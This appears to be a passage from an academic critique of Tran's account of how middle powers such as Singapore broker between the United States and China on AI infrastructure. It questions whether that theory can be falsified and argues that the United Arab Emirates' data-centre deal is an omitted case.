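Staying between the United States and China may also be getting harder. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, read the State Department's August draft letter to mean that partners must choose between the two. All three of Tran's examples signed the San Francisco Declaration in November. Tran could reply that this is selective alignment, since the declaration does not stop Singapore from working with China on other things. But if delaying, joining and mediating all count as brokerage, it is hard to see what evidence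 could contradict the theory. Tran acknowledges that it is not a complete causal theory and claims no direct link between a country's position and its leverage.

Tran also leaves out the United Arab Emirates, which has perhaps gained more than any of the three. The UAE got its large data centre by moving closer to Washington and partly giving up its position between the United States and China. Its earlier ties to China may have given Washington a reason to reward that move. Denmark had no comparable shift to offer, and the UAE cannot easily repeat its own.
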